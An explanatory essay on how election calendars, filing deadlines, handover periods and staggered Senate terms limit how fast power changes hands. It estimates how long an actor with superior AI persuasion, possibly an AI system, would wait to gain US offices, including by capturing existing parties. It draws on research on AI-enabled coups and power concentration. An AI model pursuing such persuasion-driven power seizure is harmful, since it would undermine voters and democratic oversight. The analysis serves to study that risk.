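# How election calendars and terms of office limit the speed at which democratic power changes hands

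## Why democracies give power for a set time

A term of office is the period for which a person or body may hold public power before someone must choose again who holds it. An election calendar is the set of rules that fixes the length of each term, the day people vote, the deadline for candidates to register, and the date the winners take office. Because of these rules, a shift in voters' opinions does not immediately change the government. A party that takes the lead in the polls in March may have to wait until autumn, or another four years, before its popularity gives it any legal power.

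Rules about time in office are very old. *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos, 2024) opens with the oldest surviving Greek law on stone, from the city of Dreros. It barred a man who had served as *kosmos*, a chief magistrate, from holding the post again for ten years. Today we would call that a term limit, a cap on how often one person may serve. A term of office, by contrast, sets how long the holder may stay before facing a fresh choice, and it makes challengers wait.

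### Fixed, semi-fixed and flexible terms

How long a parliament sits depends on whether anyone can end its term early. *Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018), a briefing for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly by the Oxford political scientist Petra Schleiter, sets out the usual classification. Every parliament has a maximum term, between three and five years in Europe. Countries differ in who, if anyone, can cut it short by dissolution, the legal act that ends a legislature's term and requires a new election.

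A term is fixed when no political decision can lawfully end it early. The United States Congress has fixed terms, and so does Norway's parliament, which sits for four years. Of the 39 parliamentary democracies in Schleiter's survey of OECD and European Union countries, Norway is the only one that does not permit early elections.

A term is flexible when a prime minister, government or president can end it at will, as the Danish prime minister can. The calendar then gives only the latest possible date for the next election.

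Semi-fixed terms lie in between. An early election is possible, but no single person or body can call one at will. Some constitutions require several actors to agree. Others allow dissolution only in particular crises, such as a failure to form a government or pass a budget, or forbid it during certain months. Romania, for example, allows dissolution only after parliament has repeatedly failed to approve a government, and never in the last six months of the president's term.

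A law described as fixing terms may still allow early elections. Canada's 2007 election law supposedly introduced fixed terms, but Schleiter points out that the Governor General could still dissolve Parliament whenever the prime minister asked. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, which Parliament repealed in 2022, allowed an early election if two-thirds of MPs voted for one, as they did in 2017. How firm a country's election calendar is depends on who can lawfully dissolve the legislature and on what grounds.

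### Government for the time being

In a 1998 essay cited by Santos Campos, the Yale political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government *pro tempore*, or "for the time being". On this view, the time limit is part of what makes a government democratic, because a majority that gave someone power with no end date would take away later majorities' right to choose.

Time limits on power also make losing an election bearable. In the lecture *Democracy Today*, Linz (1997) observed that the electorate or its representatives can reverse most democratic decisions after a limited period. For example, the US administration that took office in 2017 gave notice that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and the next administration rejoined it in February 2021. Opponents of the withdrawal had to wait for an election, but they knew roughly when it would come.

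Later elections cannot easily undo some decisions, and Linz singled out secession and the basic terms of a federation. He therefore thought it very questionable to settle a secession on 50.3 per cent of the votes cast. For matters like these, constitutions typically require larger majorities, slow procedures or a referendum. These requirements also protect the election calendar, because without them a party that won one election could use its majority to postpone the next. Linz warned that even a well-justified change to a constitution breeds distrust of politicians, citing the removal of bans on presidential re-election in some Latin American countries.

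Linz's principle explains why power has to end, but not why a challenger should have to wait for the end of a fixed term. If voters could dismiss the government at any time, the country would still have government for the time being, so fixed terms need a separate justification.

### Reasons for making voters wait

In *Election Time* (2004), the political theorist Dennis Thompson identifies three properties of elections that people tend to take for granted. Elections come at intervals (periodicity), most citizens vote on the same day (simultaneity), and the result stands until the next election (finality). In a later book version (2010), he ties each property to popular sovereignty, the capacity of majorities to control government.

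Regular elections free today's majority from being bound by the choices of past majorities. This is a reason to hold the next election and, if anything, to hold it soon.

Simultaneous voting ensures that the result expresses the will of one definite majority. If each citizen could cast a vote at any time during the year, a politician might win over pensioners in January and students in June, losing the pensioners in between, and end up with a total that never matched the country's opinion at any one moment. Thompson also argues from equality. If everyone votes with the same information, no one's choice is worth more than anyone else's, and people who go to the polls together show that they are taking part on equal terms. For these reasons Thompson objects to publishing exit polls while voting continues and is wary of early and postal voting.

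Anyone who hopes to win power through a burst of persuasion therefore has to time it to coincide with the vote. Early voting makes the timing somewhat less exact, since the burst cannot change ballots already cast, but ballots cast during it still count even if the voters later change their minds.

Finality is the property that makes challengers wait. An election gives the winning majority authority until the next election. A different majority that forms six months later may be just as large, but it does not yet have that authority. Thompson was writing about the United States, where this holds quite strictly. It holds less well in countries with flexible terms, or where voters can force a recall, a vote on removing an official before the term ends.

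The reasons above don't depend on voters being wrong, but an older argument does. *The Federalist 63*, a 1788 New York newspaper essay that scholars generally attribute to James Madison, defended the proposed American constitution's plan for a Senate whose members would serve for six years. Madison wrote that the people may sometimes be "misled by the artful misrepresentations of interested men" and call for measures that they will soon regret. A steady second chamber could delay those measures until the people had thought again. Madison was writing about a body that could block laws, not about the gap between elections, but the same reasoning applies. If a campaign of deception can win a majority in weeks, a wait of two years gives people time to discover that they were misled.

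The argument assumes that the deception will wear off, or that someone will expose it, before the vote. Madison recognized that a large country is less prone to sudden passions, but that its people may also stay misled for longer once misrepresentations have spread. If a campaigner can keep up the persuasion for the whole wait, delay only postpones the result. Delay also holds back a majority with a sound complaint for as long as one that has been fooled.

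Madison thought that very short terms weaken responsibility, because voters cannot fairly judge an assembly that sits for one year on projects that take six. Santos Campos reports a related complaint about modern democracies, that politicians who must face voters within two to five years neglect anything whose benefits come later. Both points favour longer terms, but a longer term also leaves people longer under a government they no longer want, and no length avoids both problems.

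### Presidents and parliaments

In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government for a fixed term, separately from the legislature. The legislature cannot dismiss a president merely for being unpopular. In the United States it must impeach and convict, and the vice-president then serves out the term without a new election. In a parliamentary system, voters choose only the legislature. The prime minister stays in office for as long as a majority there allows it, so the government can fall on any sitting day and a new one can take over from the same parliament without an election. Schleiter notes that restricting early elections does not necessarily make governments last longer, because parties settle their crises by changing the government within the sitting parliament. Some countries mix the two systems. France has a directly elected president who can dissolve the National Assembly,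 and a prime minister whom the Assembly can bring down. Linz (1990), in *The Perils of Presidentialism*, considered the rigidity of presidential terms a serious weakness, since a country may be stuck for years with a leader who has lost all support. Mainwaring and Shugart (1993), in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, broadly agreed that parliamentary government suits democracy better than presidential government as countries usually practise it, but insisted that presidential constitutions vary too much to be judged as a group. The rigidity of presidential terms also closes off most of a challenger's ways into the top office before the next election.

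### If an actor could win over voters in weeks

All these arguments took shape when changing an electorate's mind was slow and expensive. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a theoretical model of how elites shape public opinion as AI makes persuasion cheaper, assuming that policies need public support and that shifting opinion is costly. When rival elites alternate in power, a leader who polarises the public gains flexibility but also makes it easy for opponents to win the public back. The prospect of losing office can therefore restrain leaders' use of cheap persuasion, although in the model rivalry can also increase polarisation, depending on persuasion costs and how long control lasts.

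If AI made persuasion fast as well as cheap, the election calendar might be one of the few things that still delayed a popular actor from taking power. Suppose an actor with much better AI than its rivals could win over most voters within weeks. How long would the rules still keep it out of office?

An AI-advantaged actor here means a person, company, state or AI system whose AI is clearly better than anyone else's. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people best placed to seize power with AI's help. It lists persuasion among the capabilities that a few of these people might keep to themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that, if AI progress began to accelerate itself, small differences in skill between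 developers could become large differences in power while democratic procedures lagged behind.

The election calendar affects these actors differently. A company, a foreign government or an AI system cannot run for president, so each would need a candidate or party to act for it, and that candidate or party would have to meet the same deadlines as any other. A head of government who gains the advantage is already in office and must win power again by a set date. The worry is that such a leader will try to move that date.

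Election calendars and fixed terms limit only the lawful routes to office, and a coup bypasses them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a less visible way around them in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In her scenario, elections continue as before, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help choose the candidates, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. A long wait for office would do little to prevent this, because the people with power would not need to hold office.

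### The steps of the estimate

Anyone with a country's constitution and election law can roughly estimate how long an actor must wait to take office lawfully. The wait runs from the day the actor has enough support to win until the day it holds the office.

1. Find the next scheduled election for the office that matters. In a parliamentary system this is the election of the legislature, even if the prize is the post of prime minister.
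2. Add the entry deadline and the transfer period. The entry deadline is how long before the election a new candidate or party must be on the ballot, and an actor that misses it usually has to wait for the election after. The transfer period is the time between the election and the winner taking office.
3. Check for staggered renewal, the practice of replacing only part of a body at each election. Where it applies, one victory may not be enough for control.
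4. Look for ways of ending the term early, such as dissolution or a recall, and note who can set them off. A route that only the actor's opponents can open shortens the wait much less than one the actor can open alone.
5. Look for replacement between elections, meaning a lawful change of leader or majority without a general election. Here the actor may need to persuade a few hundred legislators or party members, not millions of voters.
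6. Find out who can change the rules themselves, and by what majority. An ordinary law that moves election day offers weaker protection than a constitutional clause that only a two-thirds vote can amend.
7. Compare the result with the actor's lead, the time it stays ahead before rivals catch up. If the lead is shorter than the wait, rivals will have comparable AI before the actor can take office, though whether they can still win the voters back depends on how well the earlier persuasion has lasted.

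## Estimating the wait under a fixed calendar

Where elections fall on set dates, estimating the wait requires only arithmetic with three lengths of time: the term length, T, from one scheduled election for an office to the next; the time from the entry deadline to the election, d; and the transfer period after the election, h. The United States is the simplest example because its fixed terms keep T constant.

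### The formula

Suppose a newcomer has just gained enough support to win an office but is not yet on any ballot. The newcomer must wait for the next entry deadline, then d months for the election, then h months for the handover. Only the wait for the deadline is uncertain. Deadlines fall every T months, so that wait can last anywhere from a day to almost a full term, depending on when the newcomer gained the support.

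If the support is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the wait for the next deadline is equally likely to take any value between 0 and T, and averages T/2. Adding d and h gives the total wait, W. It is at least d + h and at most T + d + h, every value in between is equally likely, and the average is:

average W = T/2 + d + h

The same reasoning gives the chance of taking office within a certain number of months, M. The election and the handover use up d + h of those months whatever happens. The newcomer therefore succeeds only if the next deadline comes within the M − d − h months that remain. Since the deadline is equally likely to come at any point in the next T months:

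chance of taking office within M months = (M − d − h) / T

A negative result means no chance at all, and a result above 1 means certainty.

This calculation uses a random moment and treats every month as equally likely because nobody knows when one AI developer might pull far ahead of the others. It also assumes that the newcomer's support lasts until election day.

### The House of Representatives

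Members of the House, the lower chamber of Congress, serve two-year terms, so T is 24 months. Elections take place in early November and new members take office on 3 January, so h is 2 months.

The entry deadline takes more work to work out. ACE Project's *Electoral Calendar*, part of an online reference work on running elections, explains that officials need time to check nomination papers and parties need time to choose candidates. Anyone who misses the deadline loses the right to stand. American deadlines come especially early because most candidates must first win a primary, a vote held months before the general election to choose a party's nominee.

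Each state sets its own deadline. Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements and deadlines for 2026 U.S. Congress elections* lists the original 2026 dates for all fifty. Illinois's deadline was 3 November 2025, exactly a year before the general election, and Delaware's was 14 July 2026, sixteen weeks before it. The median deadline is 17 March, 7.6 months before the vote. Weighting by seats hardly changes this, because states with deadlines on or before 10 March elect more than half of the House. Under those dates, a new party that started on 11 March could not have won a majority through the primaries even if it had taken every seat still open. It is therefore reasonable to set d at 8 months.

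With these numbers, a newcomer waits between 10 and 34 months for a House seat, and 22 months on average. The chance of taking office within a year is (12 − 8 − 2) / 24, or about 8 per cent.

That range is wide because missing a filing deadline can delay taking a seat by two years. Pennsylvania's party candidates had to file by 10 March 2026. Someone who gained enough support there on 1 March could have filed, won in November and taken the seat on 3 January 2027, after ten months. Someone who gained the same support on 1 April and wanted a party's nomination would have to wait 33 months, until 3 January 2029.

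### The presidency

Presidents serve for four years, so T is 48 months. The election is in early November, and the winner takes office on 20 January, about 2.5 months later.

The United States has no national deadline for entering a presidential race, as Ballotpedia's *Filing deadlines for independent presidential candidates, 2024* notes. Candidates must qualify state by state. The earliest filing deadline in the Federal Election Commission's *2024 Presidential Primary Dates and Candidate Filing Deadlines for Ballot Access* (2024) was Nevada's, on 16 October 2023, nearly 13 months before the general election.

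A strong candidate might survive missing Nevada, but missing the fourteen states that held primaries on 5 March 2024, including California and Texas, would have been much harder to overcome. Those states' deadlines ran from 10 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, with a midpoint of 11 December, about 11 months before the general election. Setting d at 11 months is a judgement about which deadlines a serious candidate has to meet, since no law makes any one date decisive.

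On that basis, a newcomer waits between 13.5 and 61.5 months for the presidency, and 37.5 months on average. The chance of taking office within twelve months is therefore zero.

### Candidates already on the ballot

Someone already on the November ballot has no deadline left to meet, so d is 0. This shortens every wait by the full length of the entry deadline.

| Office and starting position | T | d | h | Range of W (months) | Average W (months) | Chance within 12 months | Chance within 24 months |
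|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, newcomer | 24 | 8 | 2 | 10 to 34 | 22 | 8% | 58% |
| House, already on the ballot | 24 | 0 | 2 | 2 to 26 | 14 | 42% | 92% |
| Presidency, newcomer | 48 | 11 | 2.5 | 13.5 to 61.5 | 37.5 | 0% | 22% |
| Presidency, already on the ballot | 48 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 50.5 | 26.5 | 20% | 45% |

The figures are lower for newcomers only because of the entry deadline, which an AI-advantaged actor may be able to avoid. A new party would have to meet the deadline. But if the actor uses its persuasive power to support a nominee already on the ballot, or wins that nominee over, its chance of having an ally in the House seat within a year is 42 per cent instead of 8 per cent. Filing deadlines therefore protect a country much better against new parties than against outsiders who take over existing ones. Such takeovers are easier to watch for once the lists close, because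 only a few people can then win and their names are public.

Strictly, d is zero only for nominees. A candidate who has filed for a primary still has to win it, and so needs enough support by primary day. In 2026 the primary was eight months before the general election in Texas but only seven weeks before it in Delaware, so d was still 8 months for a Texan who had filed but was not yet popular.

Filing can take little money or effort. According to Ballotpedia's list, a House candidate needed 25 signatures in Tennessee, and a party candidate in New Hampshire needed 100 signatures and $50. The filing deadline mostly delays people who did not plan ahead, since a group that expected to gain an advantage in AI by the autumn could have entered candidates in the spring.

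### How the Twentieth Amendment shortened the handover

The Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution sets the handover dates. The terms of members of Congress end at noon on 3 January, and those of the president and vice-president end at noon on 20 January (Justia, *Twentieth Amendment of the US Constitution*). Their successors' terms begin when the old ones end.

The gap used to be much longer, largely by accident. In September 1788 the Confederation Congress, the national legislature that preceded the present one, chose the first Wednesday of the following March, which was 4 March, for the new government to start work. Since the Constitution sets terms in whole years, later terms began on 4 March too. The Constitution also required Congress to meet each year on the first Monday in December. As a result, unless the president called an earlier session, a new Congress first met thirteen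 months after its election, as Larson and Shesol describe in *The Twentieth Amendment*. With today's terms and filing deadlines, a gap of that length would raise a newcomer's average wait for a working seat in the House from 22 months to 33.

Meanwhile, the old Congress kept its powers. President Warren Harding's plan to subsidise private shipbuilding became an issue in the 1922 elections, in which the Republicans lost 70 House seats. Harding called the outgoing Congress back in November to pass the bill anyway. Outgoing House Republicans supported it by 84 votes to 17, and ten of the 84 later received presidential appointments. Opponents in the Senate blocked the bill with a filibuster.

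The episode prompted George Norris, a Republican senator from Nebraska, to propose moving the start of terms to January. The Senate passed the proposal repeatedly, but the Republican leaders of the House blocked it until their party lost its majority there. Congress sent it to the states in March 1932, and they finished ratifying it the following January. In a report that Justia reproduces in part, the Senate committee argued that the old delay had lost its purpose, because the whole country now learned the result within hours and members could reach Washington within days. The committee also objected that if no presidential candidate won a majority of the electoral votes, the choice would go to a House whose members the voters had just rejected.

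For the presidency, the Twentieth Amendment cut the gap between election and inauguration from about sixteen weeks to ten. Larson and Shesol show why even a few weeks can matter. South Carolina's convention voted to leave the Union in December 1860, and half a dozen more states followed over the next six weeks, while Abraham Lincoln, the president-elect, could not yet act. In the winter of 1932–33, the defeated Herbert Hoover pressed Franklin Roosevelt to endorse policies Roosevelt opposed. A long transfer period keeps a new majority from acting and leaves power with people who no longer answer to voters.

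In the mid-1980s, Senators Claiborne Pell and Charles Mathias proposed an amendment to bring the inauguration forward to 20 November, but it failed. It would have reduced the newcomer's average wait for the presidency by only about two months, to 35.5 months, because most of that wait comes from the four-year term and the early filing deadlines.

### The next American handovers

The wait depends heavily on the starting date, which an average does not show. In early December 2026, the United States has just elected the House that takes office on 3 January 2027. A newcomer who became popular this month has missed that election.

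The next general election for both the House and the presidency is on 7 November 2028. The new House takes office on 3 January 2029, 25 months from now, and the new president on 20 January 2029, about 25 and a half months from now. The wait for the House is a little longer than the newcomer's average. The wait for the presidency is a full year shorter than its average because the current president is nearly halfway through the term.

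The filing deadlines come well before those dates. If the states keep roughly to their earlier timetables, most of the important presidential deadlines will fall between November 2027 and early January 2028, and half the states will close filing for the House by about mid-March 2028. Someone who needed a party's nomination and became popular just after the presidential deadlines could not become president until 20 January 2033. Someone who just missed the House deadline would have to wait until 3 January 2031 to take a seat.

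### Handovers that take a day, or a year and a half

Transfer periods are very different in other countries. In Britain h is effectively zero. The leader of the winning party takes power only a few hours after the result is clear, according to the Institute for Government's *Preparation for government by opposition parties or leadership challengers*. In 2024 Britain voted on a Thursday and Keir Starmer became prime minister the next day, as the Associated Press reported in *The UK election winner only becomes prime minister when King Charles III* (2024). *Once the election results are in, what happens next?*, by the constitutional scholar Andrew Blick, contrasts this with the United States, where that year's election was on 5 November and the inauguration was on 20 January.

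The Institute for Government calls the speed of British handovers unusual. Canada has the same parliamentary tradition but allows a transition period. The institute is concerned that new British ministers arrive exhausted from the campaign and have had little time to work out how they would govern. To reduce the problem, senior civil servants hold confidential talks with opposition parties before an election. A quick handover shortens the wait but favours a party that has already prepared for government.

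In countries where no party usually wins a majority, h depends on how long the parties take to agree on a coalition. The extreme case is Belgium after the election of 13 June 2010. According to Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime*, a caretaker government ran the country for 541 days until the next government took office on 6 December 2011. That delay was longer than the shortest possible wait for a newcomer to the American presidency, even when the wait is counted from the filing deadline.

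*The early signs are that Belgium is heading toward more political deadlock* (2014), an article on a London School of Economics blog, explains how the coalition talks stalled. The election made the N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party, the largest in Dutch-speaking Flanders and the Socialist Party the strongest in French-speaking Wallonia. The two had little in common on economic policy or state reform, and they tried for months to reach a compromise. King Albert II asked seven people from five parties to mediate in various roles. DW's *Deadlock broken* (2011) reported that the eventual government had six parties and a 180-page coalition agreement.

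The N-VA was not among the six. In a system like this, h is a guess based on past negotiations, and the party with the most seats can stay out of government until the next election. An actor that had persuaded a third of the voters would also have to persuade other party leaders, who might refuse to work with it however popular it was. An estimate for a coalition country should therefore give a range for h and a separate probability that the actor never enters government.

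### Actors who choose their moment

The formula assumes that support arrives at random, but everyone knows the election dates in advance and can work towards them. The Democratic Party settled its 2028 presidential calendar in August 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Democrats' 2028 presidential calendar gives Black and Latino voters and union members* (2026) lists the opening dates as 22 January 2028 for South Carolina and 1 February for Nevada. Some likely candidates had already visited the early states by August 2026. Maham Javaid's *Democrats approve a new primary election calendar, putting South Carolina first* (2026) reports that only six states may vote before Super Tuesday, 7 March 2028, when many others hold their primaries.

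For a patient actor that controls its own timing, the minimum wait is a better guide than the average. If it gains support just before the entry deadline, it waits only d + h, which is 10 months for the House and 13.5 months for the presidency. If its candidate already has a nomination, it can gain support in the last weeks of the campaign and wait little more than h.

Few actors would have that much control. A company can decide when to use its AI for persuasion, but not when its research will put it ahead or when its rivals will catch up. A lead that began in December 2026 and lasted nine months would end before the first presidential primary. Waiting would not help, because it would use up the lead. The random-moment formula suits an actor whose lead is short compared with the election cycle, while the minimums suit one whose lead is long enough to wait for a favorable date. Opponents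 also know the election dates and can prepare for them.

### Deadlines that differ and deadlines that move

The deadline d varies widely between states. A House newcomer's chance of taking office within a year is 8 per cent with the single value of d used here, but about 26 per cent with Delaware's deadline of 3.7 months and zero with the Illinois deadline of 12 months.

Independents, who run without a party, often have more time because they skip the primaries. In Delaware they could file for the House until 1 September 2026, which would raise the one-year chance to about a third. Illinois gave them until 26 May, almost seven months after the deadline for the established parties, but required signatures equal to at least 5 per cent of those who had voted in the district's last general election. Georgia required an independent to collect 27,992 signatures, while a party's candidate needed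 none. Texas set the same December date for independents as for party candidates. Candidates can also run as write-ins, whose names voters must add to the ballot by hand.

In the FEC's 2024 list, the typical deadline for independent presidential candidates is in early August, three months before the election. Setting d to 3 raises the chance of taking office within a year from zero to about 14 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the deadline in North Carolina and Utah was 5 March, and the FEC warns that officials may have to check petitions before the listed dates. An independent seeking a place on every state's ballot would have had to start about eight months before the election, which lowers the chance to 3 per cent.

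State lawmakers can also move their deadlines, even in the middle of an election year. In 2026 Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee reopened filing for the House after redrawing their districts, as Ballotpedia's *Thirty-nine candidates are running for Louisiana's six U.S. House districts* (2026) reported. Louisiana moved its deadline from 13 February to 7 August, which cut d from almost nine months to less than three. Tennessee's legislature adopted its new map on 7 May and let candidates file until noon on 15 May, according to the Tennessee Secretary of State's *Secretary of State's Office Announces Candidate Qualifying Deadline for Congressional Districts* (2026). Term lengths and handover dates are much harder to change because the federal Constitution sets them.

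When a House member dies or resigns, the state holds a special election, so a newcomer might enter the House without waiting for November. The FEC's *Federal Election Activity periods for each state (2026)* mentions special elections in six districts across California, Georgia, New Jersey and Texas. A few seats would rarely change which party controls the chamber, though they could when the parties are nearly tied.

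### One office is not control of a government

How much an estimated wait tells us about a change of power depends on which office it is measured for. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026), including at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Yet Donald Trump remains president until 20 January 2029 and can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member takes part.

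An actor that wanted to pass laws against determined opposition would therefore need the House, the presidency and the Senate, where only about a third of the seats come up at each election. It would have to wait for whichever of the three took longest to win. An actor that wanted only to stop new laws or open investigations would need just a House majority, so the shorter House estimate would apply.

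## Bodies that are replaced one part at a time

The US Senate holds elections every two years, as often as the House does, yet a newcomer would need longer to win control of it than to win the presidency. The reason is staggered renewal: senators serve for six years, and voters fill only about a third of the seats at each election. More than twenty second chambers use some form of it, according to Willumsen, Goetz and Stecker, in *Does Staggered Membership in Legislatures Matter?*

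The Constitution's original text, reproduced in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 3, Clauses 1 and 2*, divides senators into three classes whose terms end two years apart. According to the U.S. Senate's website, the first senators split into these classes on 15 May 1789, with no state's two senators in the same class, and drew lots to decide which class would leave after two years, which after four and which after six. Each class now has 33 or 34 seats. Ballotpedia's *Classes of United States Senators* lists Class II terms as ending in January 2027, Class III terms in 2029 and Class I terms in 2031. Voters filled the Class II seats last month and will fill Class III in November 2028 and Class I in November 2030.

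### Two elections for a newcomer, one for an established party

Suppose a new party with no senators wins every regular Senate race in November 2028. It gains the 34 Class III seats, 17 short of the 51 needed for a majority. Special elections to fill vacancies might add a seat or two that year, but not 17. If the party also wins all 33 Class I seats in November 2030, it will have 67 seats and control of the Senate from January 2031, 49 months from now.

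The second election makes every wait for a Senate majority 24 months longer than the wait for the House. With the same entry deadline and transfer period, a newcomer waits between 34 and 58 months, with an average of 46, compared with 37.5 months for the presidency. Even a new party whose candidates are already on the ballot waits at least 26 months.

These figures assume that the newcomer wins every race, which no party does. To reach 51 seats in two elections, it must win 51 of 67 races, or 76 per cent. A newcomer that won 60 per cent, which would be an extraordinary result, would have about 20 seats after one election, 40 after two and 60 after three. It would therefore need a third election, two years after the second, to reach 51.

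A party with 45 senators can take control in one election with a net gain of six seats, or five if the vice-president, who breaks ties, belongs to the party. The Democrats took control this way in 1948, when they went from 45 seats to 54 in a chamber of 96 (U.S. Senate, *Party Division*). They did so again last month. They had 47 seats before the vote (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026) and gained nine, which gives them a 56–44 majority from January (Newsday, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). The Republicans also took control by gaining nine seats in 2014.

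An established party's chances still depend on which class is up for election, because it can gain only seats it does not already hold. The U.S. Senate's *Class I* lists 17 Democrats, 14 Republicans and two independents who both sit with the Democrats. If those seats stay as they are until 2030, the Republicans could gain up to 19 that year and the Democrats up to 14.

Staggered elections therefore delay outsiders far more than those who win over an existing party. An AI-advantaged actor that founded its own party this month could not control the Senate before 2031. If it instead won over a party with forty-odd senators, it could have a majority in January 2029.

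A new party can gain influence in the Senate before it has a majority. Convicting an impeached president takes 67 votes, so a party with 34 senators could block a conviction by itself. If the two older parties divided the other 66 seats fairly evenly, each would also need the new party's votes to pass anything the other opposed.

The Republican Party is the only new party since the 1850s to win the Senate. It had one senator in 1855, 20 of 66 in 1857 and 26 of 66 in 1859, when it was already the largest party in the House, with 116 of 238 seats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*. It gained a Senate majority only in 1861, after Southern senators had left to join the Confederacy. It then had 31 of the 50 remaining seats, which would not have been a majority of the earlier 66. Staggered terms were one obstacle.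 Another was that state legislatures chose senators at the time, so the party had to win those first. The Populists, another new party, never had more than five senators at once in the 1890s.

### Why the framers chose rotation

Wirls (2015) argues in *Staggered Terms for the US Senate* that staggering was meant to limit the Senate's insulation from public opinion. Historians have usually treated it as part of a plan to create that insulation, in line with Madison's case for a steady second chamber. Americans of the revolutionary period called the practice "rotation" and valued it because it regularly brought in new members. The Constitutional Convention added it to make a long term acceptable to delegates who feared an insulated Senate, and supporters of the Constitution later presented it as a safeguard against a Senate aristocracy. Wirls finds it ironic that rotation became the basis for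 calling the Senate a permanent body.

On 26 June 1787 the Constitutional Convention debated how long senators should serve, a debate Alderfer introduces in *CC Day 28*. General Pinckney of South Carolina worried that senators with long terms would settle where the government sat and stop representing their states. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts thought the people would never accept more than four or five years. Madison was comfortable with nine. James Wilson of Pennsylvania responded to the popular fear that a long-serving body would gradually extend its power until it became hereditary. He said that a third of the members would leave every three years, so the Senate would always contain three groups with different terms and different views. The nine-year proposal lost eight states to three. A six-year term, with a third of the senators leaving every two years, passed seven to four.

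Madison used rotation in much the same way in *The Federalist 63*. He based his case for delay on a small chamber with long terms. He mentioned the "periodical change of members" only later, as one obstacle a corrupt Senate would face if it tried to make itself a tyranny.

The effect of staggering elections depends on who the challenger is and what system would have been used instead, whatever the framers intended. The table compares three ways of electing a chamber and leaves out entry deadlines and transfer periods.

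| Who is elected, and how often | Wait for a party that needs one good election | Wait for a newcomer that wins every race |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chamber, every two years | 0 to 2 years, average 1 | 0 to 2 years, average 1 |
| A third of the chamber, every two years | 0 to 2 years, average 1 | 2 to 4 years, average 3 |
| The whole chamber, every six years | 0 to 6 years, average 3 | 0 to 6 years, average 3 |

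Staggered elections let an established party win much sooner than a single election every six years would, which supports Wirls's reading. A newcomer waits three years on average under either system, but staggering removes both the very short waits and the very long ones, so it works best against a short burst of popularity. A newcomer whose support lasted one year from a random moment would have a one-in-six chance of catching an election for the whole chamber, and no chance of winning a staggered chamber. If its support lasted four years, it would be certain to win the staggered chamber but would have only a two-in-three chance of winning the other.

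Minnesota does not stagger the terms of its state senators. In 2018 the Democrats won the state's lower house, but only one state Senate seat was on the ballot and the Republicans kept control of the chamber. With staggered terms, the Democrats could have contested a share of the Senate seats that year. Michael (2019), in *How the Minnesota Senate Lost Its Stagger*, reports that Governor Tim Walz complained that the Senate was obstructing his election mandate.

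### Staggering also slows reversal

Staggered Senate terms delay a new party's removal as well as its rise to power. Suppose the party wins every race in 2028 and 2030, then loses all its public support the day after the second election. It holds none of the Class II seats up for election in 2032, so it doesn't have to defend any seats until November 2034. It therefore keeps its majority until January 2035, four years after taking control. Throughout that time it has 67 votes, enough to convict an impeached official or give the Senate's approval to a proposed constitutional amendment. In the House, the same collapse would cost it every seat by January 2033.

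Staggered elections protect a country from a group that persuades voters only briefly, provided the persuasion wears off before the second election, when voters fill more of the seats. If it wears off after the second election, staggering protects the group instead, because voters can then remove its members only a few seats at a time.

Alexander Hamilton saw a related danger in *The Federalist 61*, published in February 1788, where he defended Congress's power to set one election date for the whole House. If each state chose its own date, he argued, the House would never be replaced all at once, and a majority with bad intentions could win over new members as they arrived in small groups. He thought a House replaced all at once might be less dangerous to liberty than one replaced gradually, even if its members served three times as long. Hamilton admitted that the danger was "merely speculative",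 and he accepted regular rotation for the Senate. He was concerned about members' influence on new colleagues, but the Senate arithmetic gives a simpler reason for concern, since a majority can outlast its public support without converting any new members.

### Other countries' chambers

Members of Japan's upper house serve six-year terms, and voters elect half of them every three years, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Japan's upper house election*. Half of the 248 seats is 124, so a party that started with no seats and won every regular contest in one election would still be one seat short of a majority.

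Japan's upper house election of July 2025 shows how staggered elections reduce the effect of a more ordinary swing. The ruling coalition won 47 of the 125 seats that voters filled, one of them a vacancy. Its 75 seats that were not up for election brought its total to 122, three short of a majority (CSIS's *Japan's Upper House Election*). If the whole chamber had been up for election and the seats had split in the same proportions, the coalition would have had about 93. Sanseito, a far-right party, won 14 seats, 13 more than three years earlier (International IDEA's *Ruling party loses majority in upper house election*, 2025), which raised its total from one to 15 (The Japan Times, 2025). With the same proportions across the whole chamber, it would have had about 28.

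Australia's 76-member Senate combines staggered terms with proportional representation. At a normal election, voters choose six of the twelve senators from each state and all four senators from the two territories. State senators serve for six years and territory senators for about three. A new party with 60 per cent of the vote everywhere would win four of the six seats in each state and one of the two in each territory, for a total of 26. The same result three years later would bring it to 50, and a majority is 39. New state senators usually take their seats on 1 July, which can be many months after the vote.

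France also renews half its Senate every three years, but nearly all the people who elect senators are municipal councillors or delegates chosen by the councils. Voters elected those councils in March 2026 and will elect new ones in 2032. A new party that became popular now would therefore face mostly the same local politicians in the 2029 Senate election. Unless it could win them over, it would make its first large gains in September 2032 and gain a majority in 2035.

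In all three of these countries the prime minister depends on the lower house to stay in office, so a staggered upper house delays control of legislation more than control of the government. The delay matters less in France, where the government can usually ask the National Assembly to overrule the Senate, than in Australia, where the Senate can reject almost any bill.

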